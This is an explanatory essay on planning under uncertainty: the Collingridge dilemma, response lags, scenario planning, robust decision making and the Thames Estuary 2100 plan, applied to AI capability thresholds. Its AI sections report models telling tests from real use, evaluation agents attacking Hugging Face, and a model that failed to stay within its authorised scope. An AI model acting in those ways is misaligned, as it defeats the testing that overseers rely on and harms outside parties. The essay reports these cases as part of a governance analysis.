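In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why it is hard to react to a technology in time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

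His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but could not have foreseen the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, millions of people had jobs and houses that depended on driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology as it spreads, and that those who gain an interest in keeping it will obstruct attempts to control it.

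Neither half of the dilemma always holds. People sometimes know about the harm early. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other experts warned that lead in petrol would endanger public health, but oil companies went on selling leaded petrol, and the last country to use it in cars stopped in 2021. Late control sometimes works, too. American regulators began to demand much cleaner exhausts in the 1970s, and they estimate that new cars now emit 98 to 99 per cent less of most exhaust pollutants than cars of the 1960s did. Regulators could do this because carmakers could add a device to the exhaust without anyone having to drive less, whereas no comparable fix could have shortened the distance between the suburbs and people's work.

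Evgeny Morozov's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, published by Edge, describes a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence them. A trade-off seems more accurate than a strict dilemma, since people gain knowledge and lose control gradually. There may be a period when they know enough to act and can still do so easily. This period will be shorter when a technology spreads quickly, and they may miss it if they take too long to decide.

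### Working out the response lag

Knight argued that because adjustment takes time, an organism can adapt better the further ahead it can see. He also noted that learning takes time and that the situation changes while people are learning about it.

The response lag is the time between the first sign of a change and an effective reaction to it. If the lag is $R$ and the quantity that people are reacting to doubles every $T$, then by the time the response takes effect the quantity has grown by a factor of

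$$2^{R/T}.$$

| Doubling time | Growth during a lag of 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 32-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 380-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold | 33,000-fold |

The two shortest doubling times are close to METR's first estimate, and one of its later ones, of how long the time horizons of AI systems take to double. A lag of two years would be quick for a major law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models to the original proposal.

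The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate, and it matters only if the response has to be scaled to whatever is growing. A speed limit works just as well when cars can go twice as fast, but a hospital built for last year's number of patients is too small if that number doubles.

The formula can be rearranged to show when preparation must start. Suppose a quantity becomes dangerous at a certain level and a response takes two years to prepare. If the quantity doubles every seven months, work must begin when it reaches 9 per cent of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, work must begin at 1.6 per cent, when the problem will look negligible to anyone who isn't extrapolating. So even a policy of waiting for a warning sign and then reacting needs a forecast, because someone has to decide which sign is early enough.

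An error in that forecast can do harm in either direction. If officials assume a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, their response will arrive about ten months late, when the quantity is already six times the dangerous level. If they assume four months and the true figure is seven, they will be ready eighteen months too soon, and may have spent money or restricted something useful unnecessarily.

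Faster growth makes forecasts more valuable to people who react slowly, but it also makes them less reliable. Suppose a forecast covers two years and its estimated growth rate could be 20 per cent too high or too low. If the estimated doubling time is seven months, the highest plausible level at the end is about 2.6 times the lowest. If it is four months, the highest is about 5.3 times the lowest.

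Shortening the lag also helps, which supports Crow and Sarewitz's emphasis on capable institutions. When a quantity doubles every four months, cutting the lag from two years to one reduces growth during the lag from 64-fold to 8-fold. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the difficulty of keeping pace among the challenges for AI governance and recommends that international standards organisations review and update their AI safety standards at regular intervals. But fixed intervals also add delay. If reviews take place every two years, a new problem will appear, on average, a year before the next review.

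The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same problem for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio's team reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This more than threefold increase implies a doubling time of less than about seven and a half months. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

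Close attention to the present may also help less with AI than Crow and Sarewitz hoped. Bengio's team found that AI models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The first sign might then be an accident or an attack, when the capability was already in use and the two years of preparation had not yet begun.

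## How to plan when the odds are unknown or disputed

When a warning may come late, planners can prepare by working out what they would do in several possible futures, deciding which signs would make them change their plans, and delaying commitments they could not reverse. The main planning methods differ in how planners choose the futures and when they commit money.

### Scenario planning

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, began by separating what was already bound to happen from what was still open. He compared the first kind of event to a flood on the lower Ganges, which follows within days of heavy rain upstream. Demand for oil was rising fast, but some producing governments would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep pumping more. Wack wrote several consistent stories about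 how this might end, including one in which the price rose sharply. He also showed that the future most managers expected, in which cheap supply kept up with demand, would require several near-miracles at once.

In October 1973 Arab producers cut oil supplies, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had already thought about what a high price would mean for their refineries and tankers, though they had not known that a war would start the crisis. Shell's success is weak evidence for scenario planning because much of the story comes from its own planners, and companies whose scenarios proved useless rarely write about them.

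A planner who wants to copy Wack starts with a decision, picks the few uncertainties that affect it most, combines them into a handful of stories, and checks how her present plan would do in each. She has to limit the number of stories because even ten yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 combinations. In the 1998 debate, Mitchell Porter suggested listing the assumptions behind the singularity and building a full matrix of scenarios. Vinge found this attractive for such a broad subject, but he thought planners often gain from concentrating on three or four scenarios and a few wild cards.

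### Robust decision making

Computers can handle far more than four futures. Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to RAND in the early 1990s, when they were working separately on problems that included climate change and the end of communism in eastern Europe. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how an imperfect computer model could still help someone make a decision. The method they developed has four steps:

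1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on what they want to achieve and propose one or more plans.
2. The analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying everything they are unsure about, without first saying how likely each future is.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

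The aim is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even though it may not be the best plan for any of them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes this approach as using computation to make better decisions instead of better predictions.

Lempert (2015) gives the management of the Colorado River as an example. Analysts found that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was likely to fall too low if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The river had averaged about 15 million over the previous century. People who disagreed about climate models could therefore see that the existing plan was in danger even without a large change in the long-run average.

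The third step changes what people have to agree on, from the river's flow in 2050 to whether the conditions that cause failure are likely enough to justify paying for protection. That is still a judgement about probability, but it comes later and covers much less.

### A worked example

Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid has to prepare for a new technology that uses a lot of electricity. Demand may grow slowly, follow its past trend or grow fast. The company has four plans:

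- Plan A maintains the existing grid and adds nothing.
- Plan B builds for trend growth.
- Plan C builds for fast growth immediately.
- Plan D builds a first stage, obtains land and permits for a second, and starts the second stage if demand passes a preset level.

The table gives invented payoffs, where higher is better. A plan's regret in a given future is how much lower its payoff is than the best plan's. Under fast growth, for example, the best payoff is C's 9 and A's is −10, so A's regret is 19.

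| Plan | Slow growth | Trend growth | Fast growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: maintain | 10 | 4 | −10 | 19 |
| B: build for the trend | 7 | 8 | −2 | 11 |
| C: build for fast growth | 2 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| D: build in stages | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Plan D is never the best plan, but in each of the three futures it is within 3 points of the best. By this measure it is the most robust plan, and the company did not have to estimate any probabilities to find it.

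A manager who prefers B could object that fast growth is very unlikely. Let $p_t$ be the probability of trend growth and $p_f$ the probability of fast growth. B and D do equally well if growth is slow. B gains 1 point over D under trend growth and loses 8 under fast growth, so B has the higher expected payoff only if

$$p_t > 8p_f.$$

To choose B over D, the manager therefore has to believe that trend growth is more than eight times as likely as fast growth. If slow growth has a 28 per cent chance, fast growth must have less than an 8 per cent chance.

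Choosing either of the other plans requires even stronger beliefs about the odds. A is better than D only if slow growth has more than a 50 per cent chance, and C is better than D only if fast growth has more than a 40 per cent chance. These are the lowest possible thresholds, since each assumes that the future in which the plan does worst cannot happen. Managers who disagree widely about the odds can still all choose D. As with the town's flood barrier, they need to know which side of a threshold the odds are on, and they cannot learn that from a point forecast of demand.

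### Who chooses the futures?

Plan D wins partly because of which futures are in the table. If the company leaves out fast growth, the largest regrets of B and D are both 3, so the regret rule no longer favors building in stages. If the company instead adds a fourth future, explosive growth, in which C breaks even, D loses 12 and the others do worse, D's largest regret rises to 12 while C's stays at 8, and C becomes the most robust plan. Because the rule ignores probability, a single extreme future can decide the outcome even if its chance is one in a million.

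The rule's recommendation also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose a reckless plan E earns 20 if growth is fast but loses 20 if it is slow and 10 if it follows the trend. Nobody in the company wants E, but including it raises D's regret under fast growth to 14 and C's to 11, so the rule now recommends C over D. It seems odd that a plan nobody would choose should affect the choice between two others, an objection the statistician Herman Chernoff made in 1954.

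Analysts can reduce these problems by publishing their lists and letting opponents add to them. They can also use regret to find the disagreements that matter, as in the comparison of B and D, and then make the decision themselves. But somebody still has to make a rough forecast to decide which futures are too far-fetched to include.

Hedging also costs money. Plan D gives up 3 points if growth is slow, because the company has paid for land and permits it may never use. That loss may be a cheap way to protect against one danger, but an organisation that hedges against every danger its staff can imagine will have little money left for anything else.

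Finally, D depends on finishing the second stage in time. If permits run out or construction is slow, D's payoff under fast growth will be less than 6. If it falls below 1, D's largest regret is greater than 8, and building everything immediately becomes the more robust choice. The case for a staged plan therefore depends on how accurately the company estimates its own response lag.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

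Plan D is a simple adaptive pathway. The planners act now where action is useful in most futures, choose signposts to watch, and decide in advance which readings will trigger the next step. *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making* gives a reason to defer the other actions. A water company that builds a new source too early may find that the source yields less than expected or isn't needed.

The best-known real example is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect London from the sea for the rest of the century. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, opened in 1984, 31 years after the flood that prompted it, and its builders expected it to last until 2030. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, began work on the plan in 2002.

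London's flood planners could not say how far the water would rise, partly because climate models left out some of the ways in which ice sheets break up. Their central case was a 90-centimetre rise in extreme water levels by 2100. They first put the worst case at 4.2 metres and later reduced it to 2.7. They then drew up four pathways, from improving the existing barrier to building a barrage across the estuary. The worst case changed which pathway looked best in the long run, but in either case London first needed to maintain and raise its existing defences. The pathways differed only after the sea had risen by more than half a metre, so the planners could leave the choice to later planners who would know more.

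They also had to work out when those people would need to choose. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) explains the method. If an indicator such as sea level now stands at $s$ and rises at a rate $v$, it will reach a threshold $S$ after $(S-s)/v$ years. If the response takes $L$ years to prepare, the planners have to decide within

$$\frac{S-s}{v} - L$$

years. Suppose the threshold is 50 centimetres above today's level and a new barrier takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the city has 70 years to decide. If it rises twice as fast, the city has only 20.

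### How the Thames plan has worked so far

The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the first major review covered ten indicators and found that the sea level in the estuary was rising faster than ever before. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the agency responded by moving the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040. The agency had favoured two of the options, but it kept all of them open after a new economic review found their costs and benefits much closer together.

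In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that officials now thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build.

| Source of the dates | New barrier needed by | Decision needed by | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 plan | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years |
| 2023 update | 2070 | 2040 | 30 years |
| 2026 report, if the work takes 30 years | 2050–2060 | 2020–2030 | 30 years |

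The date by which London would need a new barrier is the same in the first two rows. The planners moved the decision because they wanted more time for planning and approval. In the third row, London needs the barrier sooner. If that earlier date is right and the work takes 30 years, the time to decide has already passed.

The new date depends on both how high the sea rises and how often the barrier closes. Brand and Haigh explain that closures need to average no more than 50 a year to leave engineers enough time for maintenance. According to the *Financial Times* report, closures may reach that number by 2035. Higher walls upstream would let the agency close the barrier less often, which is one reason to raise them early. The planners estimate future closures with a model that simulates many combinations of tides, storms and sea levels, so they still use probabilities where available, even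 in a plan designed for deep uncertainty.

It is not yet clear whether this approach has succeeded. Regular monitoring uncovered problems decades before the deadline, and the agency changed its dates instead of defending the old ones. But building a new barrier will be much harder than changing dates. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* put the cost of the whole plan at £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, about 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, and said government grants would not cover it. Three years later, the *Financial Times* report put the new barrier alone at £20 billion or more. The agency also owns only 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences, so it depends on many other owners to act when conditions reach a trigger.

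### What evaluations have found

Few adaptive plans have run long enough for anyone to compare their results with those of ordinary plans, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on how people choose. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery. Some saw the uncertainties as a set of scenarios and others as a probabilistic forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose policies that did well across the full range of futures. They seem to have done so largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

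If planners neglect bad outcomes, this result counts in favour of scenarios. But it also supports the objection that the worst case can dominate. Because the participants were making choices in an experiment, the result cannot show that real fisheries would do better.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments that found a more serious problem. He asked experts to think through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The more possibilities they considered, the more likely each one seemed, until the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 100 per cent. The experts who were usually best at seeing several sides of a question were the most affected.

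Scenarios therefore seem better for finding out how a plan could fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail. A planner can use them to discover that plan B does badly if growth is fast. She should then estimate the chance of fast growth separately, for instance from the record of past trend breaks, and check that her probabilities add up to one.

### Vinge's scenarios and symptoms

Vinge, whose essay made the best-known case for unpredictability, told computer scientists in a talk not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection (Vinge, 2005). He suggested working out a variety of credible scenarios instead, and admitted that these would not cover every surprise.

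He based three of his own four scenarios on what might happen to the growth in computing power. In one, almost everything comes to depend on semiconductors, then something makes them fail together and the growth ends in collapse. In another, the growth levels off, and programmers spend their careers maintaining old software. In the third, it continues long enough to produce the singularity. The fourth is about how people use computers, with governments using cheap, tiny devices to enforce the law everywhere. This would require only a few more years of hardware improvement and some unpleasant advances in software.

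Two years later, Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) described the levelling-off in more detail. Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly. Customers would see less reason to buy faster chips, so manufacturers would slow their improvements even though no physical limit required it. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would stagnate last.

In 1998, Vinge had also listed signs of the opposite future besides the shift to biological methods in software. One was lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving from one industry to another. Another was that the most productive research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, presumably because machines were doing more of the work.

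He noted that some large software projects would fail whichever way things went. A symptom is useful only if it is more likely in one future than in another. If trend growth was 12 times as likely as fast growth before the observation, and the symptom is three times as likely under fast growth, the odds afterwards are

$$12 \times \frac{1}{3} = 4$$

to one. In the example of the power grid, this takes the company across the threshold of eight to one, and it should switch from B to D. A symptom that is equally likely in both futures leaves the odds at 12 to one, however alarming it is. Vinge gave no such ratios and no numbers that would count as a sign, such as how long unemployment would have to last. His symptoms are therefore signposts without triggers, and two people could look at the same figures and disagree about whether a sign had appeared.

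Vinge also favored planning for the long term in case the singularity didn't come, since plans for more than fifty years ahead could then matter a great deal. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, and thought long-term planning would be impractical if it came. His reasoning is sound if plans make no difference after a singularity. A future in which every plan does equally well adds the same amount to each plan's expected value, so a planner can ignore it. Ignoring a singularity that some plans could make safer would be a mistake, though, and Vinge thought some could. He hoped for a slow transition and feared an abrupt one during an arms race, in which two governments might take very big chances to be first.

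### Thresholds in AI development

Several AI companies have adopted rules that take effect when a model reaches a set level of capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area must have safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. The company therefore doesn't have to predict when a model will reach either level, but it does have to notice when one does and have the safeguards ready.

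According to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. A ten-year review cycle like the one on the Thames would have been too slow for this change.

The Critical threshold led to tighter controls but not to a long halt. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. But OpenAI began releasing a restricted version two days after naming the level.

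A company can also change a trigger before reaching it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for a company that thinks a less careful rival would overtake it. But the public can rely much less on a promise that depends on the company's lead, because the pressure to continue will probably be greatest when competitors are close.

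Some of the strongest responses came after an incident, not after a model crossed a threshold. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report on the incident. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, by contrast, the warning came from tests. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

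### Preparations that cannot wait

A government might leave the hardest problems until AI systems can help solve them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that this will work for only some problems. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the usual speed, the 31 years of technological progress between the North Sea flood and the opening of the Thames Barrier would take about three.

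Some problems, such as a small group using early AI systems to seize power, would arise before the systems that could help with them. Some opportunities would also be lost early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share the resources of space while none of them knows which will reach those resources first. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has less reason to agree. Laws and institutions also take a long time to create, even if good advice becomes easy to get.

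Some preparations for the explosion would be worth the time even if it never came. Rules that stop anyone from using AI to take over a government would be useful even if progress were slow, just as raising London's river walls was worthwhile under every sea-level scenario. A detailed treaty on mining asteroids would be harder to justify. Governments can start with the preparations that are cheap or useful in most futures and wait for a trigger before beginning the others.

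### Slowing the change itself

Planners usually treat the speed of change as something they have to adapt to, but people may also be able to slow it down. If a capability took twice as long to double, it would grow by the same amount before planners responded as it would if they responded in half the time.

A slowdown helps people most when they have not hedged. In the power-grid example, moving ten percentage points of probability from fast growth to trend growth raises plan B's expected payoff by 1 point but plan D's by only 0.1. A society with capable institutions and staged plans therefore gains less from a slowdown than one that has prepared only for the trend.

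Proposals to slow AI development, including an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", became prominent in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, however, and the other two steps, which would change the doubling time, need competitors and governments to agree.

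Others rejected the idea. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

There are serious arguments against slowing down. The fastest developers set the pace of the frontier, so if only the careful ones slow down, the doubling time may hardly change and the less careful ones may take the lead. A slowdown also delays benefits such as new drugs, and the deaths of patients waiting for them are as real as deaths in an accident. If companies keep buying chips while they pause training, they may progress faster afterwards than they would have without the pause, just when people have begun to relax.

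The strength of these arguments depends mostly on whether companies and governments can check that others are keeping to an agreement, and on what people do with the extra time. A two-year delay would help a government little unless it used the time to act, for example by finishing a response it had already begun. London could do this if its barrier lasted two years longer.
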